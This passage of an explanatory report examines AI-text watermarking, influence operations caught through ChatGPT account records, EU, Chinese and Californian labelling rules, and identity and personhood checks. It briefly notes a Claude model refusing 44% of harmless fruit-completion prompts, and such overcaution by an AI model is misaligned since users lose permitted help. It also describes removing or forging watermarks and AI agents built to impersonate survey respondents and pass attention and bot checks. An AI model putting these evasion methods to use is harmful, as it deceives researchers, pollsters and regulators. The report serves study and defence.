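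Across many sentences "high" wins as often as "steep", so the quality of an individual answer does not suffer. There is a small cost in variety, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out. With one fixed key, repeated answers to the same request become more alike. Google also designed a "distortionary" version that gives a stronger mark for a slight loss of quality, according to Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?*

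Google tested SynthID-Text on live users of its Gemini chatbot by watermarking part of the traffic. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). This is unsurprising, because Google used the version of the watermark designed to preserve quality. Google also ran the trial itself and published only aggregate results. The ratings don't measure how often a detector recognises watermarked text after people have pasted it into letters and reviews.

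Nemecek and colleagues independently tested detection using the public SynthID-Text code on two small open models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. The green-list example above would give a rate of 98% at 200 tokens, so its assumed 65% share of green tokens was generous. Watermarked computer code was hardly detectable. The researchers used the simplest detector, which averages the values. Google also supplies a trained detector, which might do better.

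Pangram caught about 97% of machine texts in the test by Desai and colleagues. That test used different texts and models, but a good style classifier probably still catches more ordinary chatbot prose than this watermark does. If models came to write exactly like people, the theoretical bound would rule out detection from style, but the watermark would still work.

### What a mark can prove

The most obvious weakness of watermarks is that rewriting the text can weaken or remove them. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that a watermark largely survives light edits, but that paraphrasing by a second model weakens it substantially and translation removes it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, call strong watermarking impossible against someone who adapts her edits to remove the watermark. The underlying proof assumes that she can produce rewrites and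 judge their quality.

Anthropic replies that a text is arguably no longer AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. That is reasonable if the question is who chose the words, but a reviewer who restates a chatbot's verdict in her own words has still used the model to judge the paper. A better defence of watermarks is that many people don't bother to rewrite. ICML caught 506 reviewers with a test that any careful rewording would have defeated.

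Someone could also imitate a watermark to frame a human author. An attacker who studies enough of a model's output can learn which words its watermark tends to favour and write new text with the same pattern. Sadasivan and colleagues warned of such forgeries in 2023, and Desyatirikov notes that researchers have since studied "watermark stealing" as a distinct attack. Nemecek and colleagues describe designs that let anyone verify a mark with a public key but not forge one. Even with these designs, an accuser could have the real model reword a rival's article and then present the watermarked result as the original. The rival's best defence would be a version history of the article.

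A genuine watermark can mislead readers about who wrote a text, even when nobody intends it to. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could give it an AI signature. Anthropic says the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas may leave nothing to detect. But it confirms that translations carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word. If a scientist writes a paper in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the whole translation will be marked, even though the ideas and the original text are hers.

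It is unknown how often a watermark detector flags human text that a model has polished. The false positive rate is measured on text with no watermark, but polished text contains some of it. Measuring the rate for polished text would require access to the company's detector and texts with known histories, like the human reviews that Saha and colleagues had models polish.

Text from models with open weights can also lack a watermark, because anyone who downloads the weights (the numbers that define a model) can run the model with software that doesn't add one. Nemecek and colleagues produced both marked and unmarked text from the same two models. Desyatirikov mentions methods that train the mark into the weights, which would make it harder to leave out, but further training can wear it away.

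An absent mark is therefore weak evidence of human authorship. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, half of them machine-written, and 30% of the machine-written ones carry a detectable mark. Among the 85 papers without one, 35 are machine-written. Finding no mark lowers the probability that a paper is machine-written from 50% to 41%.

Checking for more companies' watermarks would help, but each company has its own keys, and the false positives add up. If an editor ran ten independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, almost 10% of human-written papers would trigger at least one.

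### Who marks text in late 2026

Among the leading developers, Anthropic and Google watermark text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including the current Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and users cannot switch it off. It may be unreliable for six older models if a developer changes certain sampling settings. Google DeepMind has watermarked text from the Gemini app and website since 2024.

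OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it, and Nemecek and colleagues still described it as withheld in September 2026. The company worried that people could easily remove the mark, that even a low error rate would produce many false flags at its scale, and that the burden would fall on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI help. This last concern differs from the bias that Liang and colleagues found in early detectors, which penalised a small vocabulary. A watermark detector doesn't do that, but people who use a chatbot to translate or rephrase will have more marked text to explain. OpenAI nevertheless supports the European code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which Google, Meta and Microsoft have also signed.

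Few people can check a text for a watermark. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. An author whose text the detector flags has to dispute the result with the company that runs it.

Without the key, Desyatirikov tested whether Claude's text carries a watermark. He gave Claude sentences that ended in a number and asked it to complete each one with one of four fruits. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the number should change the fruit Claude chooses most often. Ten versions of a published test detected no watermark in text from Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In a redesigned test, the share of the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were not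 watermarked at the time.

That looked like a watermark, but Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. Under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, this made the result inconclusive. After Anthropic added watermarks to the other two models, he tested them again. The variation in Sonnet 5 rose from 12 points to 47, with a pattern like Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed almost none. He thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation. But an unmarked open model had varied by 59 points in the same test, so only Anthropic's detector can confirm whether a given text is watermarked.

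Verifying what the mark reveals about users is even harder. Anthropic says the mark carries no identifying information. If a company secretly gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could detect this. An auditor would have to inspect how the company manages its keys.

### What account records revealed

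A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can also see what people type into it. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the campaigns "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to online publications, mostly about the conflict between Iran and the United States. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared or reappeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They also used it to write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

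The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. They seem to have written much of what the centre published, so a perfect detector would have classified that material as human-written. The deception was about who was behind the centre. The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content.

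The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors. The reports described the operations, including some that OpenAI might not otherwise have connected to the accounts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, as saying that this shortcut "helped get them caught". The accounts also appeared to originate in Russia and Iran, although the operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location. They wrote their prompts mostly in Russian and Persian.

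The Russian operators' reports took credit for some events they had not caused, so OpenAI looked for outside evidence of their claims. In one report, the operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian outlet had reported such an event, and a member of the European Parliament responded to a Polish news story about it.

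Outsiders can check the public side of these campaigns. According to NPR, NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British publication. *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, written by Langmoen for the broadcaster RFE/RL, examines one of the invented journalists. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that another name, "Michael Harrison", had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. This supports OpenAI's account, because Meta has its own records.

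But outsiders cannot repeat the work that linked the articles to the accounts. It depends on private prompts, connection data and links between accounts, which OpenAI can't publish in full without exposing its methods and possibly other people's conversations. An editor at one of the outlets would have seen only a fluent article and a plausible biography. A detector might have flagged the prose, but many genuine journalists also use chatbots to polish their work. OpenAI says it shared information with the authorities, who may be able to examine the evidence more closely. The public has to rely on OpenAI, which decides which cases to disclose and has an interest in appearing vigilant.

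Account records also cover only one company's service. If the operators had run an open model on their own computers, no provider would have had their prompts. A journal that doubts an ordinary review cannot expect a chatbot company to search its users' conversations. A company could keep copies of its model's answers and search them for close matches to a disputed text, but it would have to store an enormous number of private exchanges. Research cited by Nemecek and colleagues describes this kind of search as a defence against paraphrasing.

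### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to create some of this evidence. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output, including text, in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Systems launched before that date have a transition period.

The Act requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible. Delbianco and colleagues point out that it also takes into account cost, the limits of each type of content and the state of the art. A watermark that a determined person can remove may therefore still comply. They propose that companies have a watermark certified before release, issue signed reports of detector results and recalibrate the detector afterwards.

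Article 50(2) exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. Such editing resembles the polishing that ICLR allowed, but a chatbot's maker cannot know in advance whether users will ask the chatbot to correct a letter or write one. Marking everything, as Anthropic does, avoids that problem but also marks some text that the law would exempt.

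A machine-readable mark is invisible to readers. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* explains that visible labels are largely the duty of whoever publishes the content. Under Article 50(4), organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or manipulate text, and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. They need not do so if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads this as requiring a genuine and documented review.

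The exception, like *The Wall Street Journal*'s defence of Druckenmiller's article, treats responsibility for a text as more important than who drafted it. Few of the texts discussed so far would need a label, even in Europe. Newspapers edit the opinion articles they publish, and a campaign that checks its candidate's page and takes responsibility for it could probably rely on the exception too. A letter to a regulator or a confidential peer review would not need a label anyway, because it is not published to inform the public.

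The invented journalists show the weakness of this approach. If a European outlet had edited one of their articles and taken responsibility for it, the article might have needed no AI label, even though its named author did not exist. A rule about AI-generated text does not address the separate deception of a false name.

To help companies comply, the European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, but in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. One part covers providers' marking and detection duties, and the other covers labelling by those who publish the content. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a system of several layers, including digitally signed metadata (information attached to a file).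 Having several layers matters for text because copying a paragraph into an email or a web form removes the metadata but leaves a watermark in the wording.

About 190 organisations have signed the code, which commits them to providing ways to detect their marks. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the code does not specify a common interface, a way to calibrate detectors or an independent audit. They want companies to release matched samples of text with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score instead of only a verdict. Outsiders could then measure how well the mark survives editing and how often the detector flags text that a person wrote and a model polished.

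### China and California

China acted earlier and put more duties on platforms. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate text must generally place a visible notice at the beginning or end of the text, or at another suitable point, and put a hidden label in the metadata of files. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. People who post AI-generated content must declare it.

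Platforms then have to check what users upload. If the metadata identifies a text as AI-generated, the platform must say so. If only the user declares it, the platform labels the text as possibly generated. If there is no declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the text as suspected. This last category again raises the problem of false positives, because a platform relying on a detector could publicly label a person's own writing as suspected. A user can ask for text without the visible notice, but the provider must then make the user's responsibility clear and keep a record for at least six months.

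| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden mark for text | Required, method left open | Required in file metadata | Not required |
| Visible label for text | For published text on matters of public interest | For text services generally | Not required |
| Exception for editorial review | Yes | No | Not applicable |

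California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them, but it doesn't cover text. Other Californian laws cover text used to deceive. Since 2019 it has been illegal to use a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A ban on using AI to fake contacts with government agencies takes effect in January 2027.

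European law may still help Californian agencies, because Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide. Regulators can ask for access to its detector, so the South Coast agency could in future test a suspicious batch of emails. A match would show that Claude had probably written or edited the text, but not whether the people named had agreed to send the emails.

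## Verifying the sender in place of the text

An agency has to check the senders, rather than the text, to find out whether the people named in emails like those to the South Coast agency agreed to send them. A named sender may not exist or may know nothing about the message, and one person may send hundreds of messages under different names. The table lists five checks, roughly in order of how much they require of people.

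| Check | Invented sender | False attribution | Many messages from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Stops only made-up addresses | Stops it only if the link reaches the real person | Hardly limits them |
| CAPTCHA | Slows simple programs | No effect | Slows simple programs |
| Identity check | Stops it, unless the documents are forged | Stops it, unless the documents are forged or stolen | Stops them |
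| Sampling audit | Estimates how common it is | Estimates how common it is | Finds them if they use other names |
| Personhood credential | Ensures that a real person is behind each entry | Limits it to one entry per credential | Limits them to one per issuer |

None of these checks shows who composed the words, since someone who passes all five can still paste in a chatbot's text.

### Email links, CAPTCHAs and identity documents

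The simplest check is to email each sender a link and count the message only after someone clicks it. If a campaigner had entered the shopkeeper's real email address without asking her, she would learn of the letter and could object. But he could also open a new account in her name and click the link himself. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that one person can easily get many email addresses and phone numbers, so they don't show that their holders are different people. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the planner Kelly Hickler suggests asking for a ZIP code, which deters few honest people. A forger could still supply one if his directory lists addresses as well as names.

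A CAPTCHA is a test that people are supposed to pass more easily than programs, such as reading distorted letters. It might have slowed the student's program in the net neutrality case. But programs can send the puzzles to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each, so 20,000 would cost less than $200. AI systems can now solve many of the puzzles without help, and harder ones would also shut out more people.

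An identity check requires a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie or a video call. If it works, it shows that the named person took part and lets the agency count that person only once. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a false licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people with their passports. Passports with chips are harder to fake because a chip reader can check the issuing state's cryptographic signature on the data. The larger problem is that the agency would have to collect and protect the identity documents of everyone who objects to a water charge.

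### Asking a sample of senders afterwards

An agency can also accept every message and later ask a random sample of the named senders whether they approved theirs. Suppose it contacts 300 of the 20,000 people named in a campaign, all of them reply and none denies writing. If a share p of all the messages were falsely attributed, the probability of finding no denials would be about

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of the messages were falsely attributed, the chance of getting no denials in 300 replies would be 4.9%, and for a larger share it would be lower still. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the messages, or 200, are falsely attributed. When no one denies writing, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies. It hardly depends on the size of the campaign, so 300 replies would give about the same percentage limit for two million messages. If three of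 the 300 people denied writing, the estimate would be 1% and the upper limit about 2.6%.

The calculation depends on replies, and the South Coast agency got only five. If 240 people confirmed their messages and 60 never answered, up to 20% of the sample could be falsely attributed, and the limit for the whole campaign would rise to about 24%.

Staff also need contact details from an independent source, such as a voter register. If they write to the email address that came with the message, a forger who controls that address can falsely confirm the message. Staff should also include the message when they ask the supposed sender about it, because a genuine sender may have forgotten it.

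An audit can't show whether any particular message outside the sample is genuine, but a board doesn't need that to judge how seriously to take 20,000 emails. It also requires nothing of the senders who aren't sampled. According to Planning Magazine, the South Coast agency is considering human verification for every submission instead. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club fears that such safeguards will discourage people from taking part.

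### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, and it need not reveal the holder's identity. Adler and colleagues, 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, set two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to trace where that person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

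For the shopkeeper, it could work like this:

1. Her phone generates a secret number and a matching public key. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that she is a real person who has not enrolled before. It adds her public key to a list of valid keys and marks her tax number as used, without recording which key is hers. The secret stays on her phone.
2. When she comments on the water charges, her phone proves to the regulator's website that it holds the secret for one of the keys on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website does not learn which key is hers.
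3. Her phone also sends a code, which cryptographers call a nullifier:

code = F(secret, name of the consultation)

F is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the code comes from the same secret; otherwise, she could make up a new code for each comment.

For "water charges 2026", her secret might give the code K7Q2. If she comments again, the website receives the same code and can reject the new comment or replace the old one. For "bus fares 2026", her secret gives an unrelated code, such as M9XD, so nobody comparing the two consultations can tell that both codes are hers. Adler and colleagues describe one code per service, but basing the code on the consultation's name also stops a regulator from linking her comments on different subjects.

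An issuer can check that someone has not enrolled before by using existing documents, biometrics such as an iris scan, or vouching by people already enrolled. Vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that she has not already enrolled, because a person with two separate circles of friends might get a credential through each.

Lost phones are another difficulty, because the issuer doesn't know which key belongs to the shopkeeper and so can't easily cancel the old one. If the issuer added a new key without canceling the old one, she would have two codes in every consultation. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that a lost or stolen credential soon stops working.

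The credential contains no name, so a holder could still sign her one comment as somebody else. She would need a separate credential to show that she lives in the district. Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that a holder could hand a verified account to an AI. They aim to limit scale, so a campaigner who wanted 20,000 comments would need 20,000 credentials.

### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the project behind it, formerly called Worldcoin. Several of Adler's co-authors worked at OpenAI, but their paper states that it endorses no particular system and does not assess whether World ID meets the paper's requirements.

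People enrol in World ID at a device called the Orb, which photographs their face and irises. Biometric Update's *World ID talk deconstructs decentralized identity model for age of bots* explains that the system turns the iris scan into a code and splits it among several computers, which can together check whether it has been recorded before. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks* gives the number of people enrolled by January 2025.

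Most uses so far are commercial. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand* describes concerts in Guatemala that reserved tickets for World ID holders. Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) reports that the system became available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. The system compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and the Zoom video, and shows a "Human" badge if all three match. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) covers a similar launch for banks, though World named no bank as a customer.

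No government consultation appears to require a personhood credential yet. In 2024, Adler and colleagues recommended using these credentials for public comments, and noted that British Columbia was already issuing a similar one.

Regulators have repeatedly objected to World, partly because it gave people cryptocurrency for enrolling. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court ordered it in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because the payments had induced people to consent. The Philippine privacy commission ordered it to stop in October 2025 for a similar reason. In Hong Kong, the privacy commissioner objected to the scans themselves, calling them "unnecessary and excessive". An issuer that used existing documents and did not pay people to enroll would avoid these objections.

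### An AI that answers surveys

Online surveys are a good test of checks on who sent a text, because scientists and pollsters pay strangers to fill them in and some survey companies already verify identities. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to see whether the usual safeguards would stop it. For each survey, the agent received an invented age, gender, race, education, income, party and home state. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then answered the questions as that person and kept track of its earlier answers.

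Surveys often include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Westwood gave the agent 20 of these checks 300 times each, and it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Other questions try to expose models by asking for something a model can produce but most people can't, such as computer code or an exact quotation from the US Constitution. The agent always declined these requests, as most people would.

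Westwood put the cost at about five cents per survey, compared with a typical payment of $1.50. To save time, he generated the answers without the part of the program that imitates human typing and mouse movements, so the pass rates apply only to the content of the answers.

A few false answers can change the result of a close poll. Westwood analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, with 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 false answers, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. In a sample of that average size, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it.

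An attacker would still need accounts on the survey company's panel, and the company would have to select those accounts. Westwood thinks polls that sample from address lists or dial random telephone numbers are probably immune, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. An agency that surveys the public instead of counting comments should therefore avoid surveys that anyone can join.

### Replies to Westwood

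In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected on a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific follow each participant over time and look for suspicious devices and patterns of answers, and Westwood did not test his agent against this monitoring. *PNAS*, which had published his study, rejected the reply. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between passing one survey and staying on a panel is sound.

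A Prolific-funded preprint then estimated the scale of the problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the preprint flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned bots rather than language models. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not given them its detection tool.

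The best evidence comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), which tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests rarely flagged the people but often caught the agents. The most effective of these checked how respondents typed, for example whether the rhythm was too even. The typing data are a provenance record, like the version histories that NeurIPS requested. Two of the other four were hidden-instruction tests like ICML's.

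| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| CintTheorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Some online failures may also come from people who looked up answers or pasted text.

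The tests caught every run of six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew all the tests, built an agent that passed every one it attempted. The agent did not attempt reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, because trying to evade it would have broken the terms of use. Zhang and colleagues consider the agent impractical for fraud because it cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 payment. That reasoning applies only to people motivated by the payment. Someone trying to reverse a close poll could submit 52 such responses for about $320, plus the cost of getting accounts onto the panel.

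Even when identity checks keep agents out, verified people can paste in machine text. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", yet *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study there in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. They may not all have used a chatbot, but Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI for such questions. This may do little harm if a pollster only wants to know how each person will vote, but a psychologist who studies how people express themselves would lose the data she needs.

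### Objections to checking senders

An employee who objects to her own company's plans may want to comment without giving her name. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent", as Adler and colleagues note. An identity check would remove her anonymity, while a personhood credential would let her use an alias. But few people can check the cryptography behind the credential, and those who don't trust it may stay silent. The website may also recognise her by her browser, whatever credential she uses.

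Other people could not get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. Issuers that use biometrics can enrol people without documents, but not people who lack a suitable device or live far from a scanner. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several kinds of issuer and keeping credentials optional for basic services.

However, an optional system can become hard to refuse. In *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials*, Larkin and DiResta (2026) write that people in their earlier study of seven national digital identity systems often enrolled because they felt they had to. Officials might also take comments without a credential less seriously. An agency could reduce that risk by reading every comment for its arguments and using credentials only to report how many people commented.

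Holders can also sell or lend their credentials. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reports that buyers could get Worldcoin credentials for as little as $30, a problem the project acknowledged. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a similar market for survey accounts, with Facebook posts offering MTurk worker numbers for sale.

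At $30 each, credentials for 20,000 comments would cost $600,000, enough to deter many campaigns, but the 52 needed to reverse a close poll would cost only $1,560. Regular checks that the original holder still has the credential would make credentials harder to trade. Zoom's system does this by comparing faces, but written comments don't include faces, and asking anonymous commenters to show theirs would make them uneasy.

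Issuers would gain power as well. A government could deny credentials to its critics, and a dishonest issuer could create them for people who don't exist. Strong privacy makes such fraud harder to detect, because a comment with a fake credential looks like any other. Several issuers would give people a choice, but if a consultation accepts credentials from three, one person can comment three times. Adler and colleagues consider that acceptable for limiting mass deception, though it would not be acceptable in a vote.

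Outside audits could catch the worst abuses. If an issuer's list contained 55,000 valid keys for a district with 40,000 adults, at least 15,000 would have to be duplicates or fakes. A smaller fraud could stay hidden, because fake keys could make up for adults who had never enrolled without pushing the total above the adult population.
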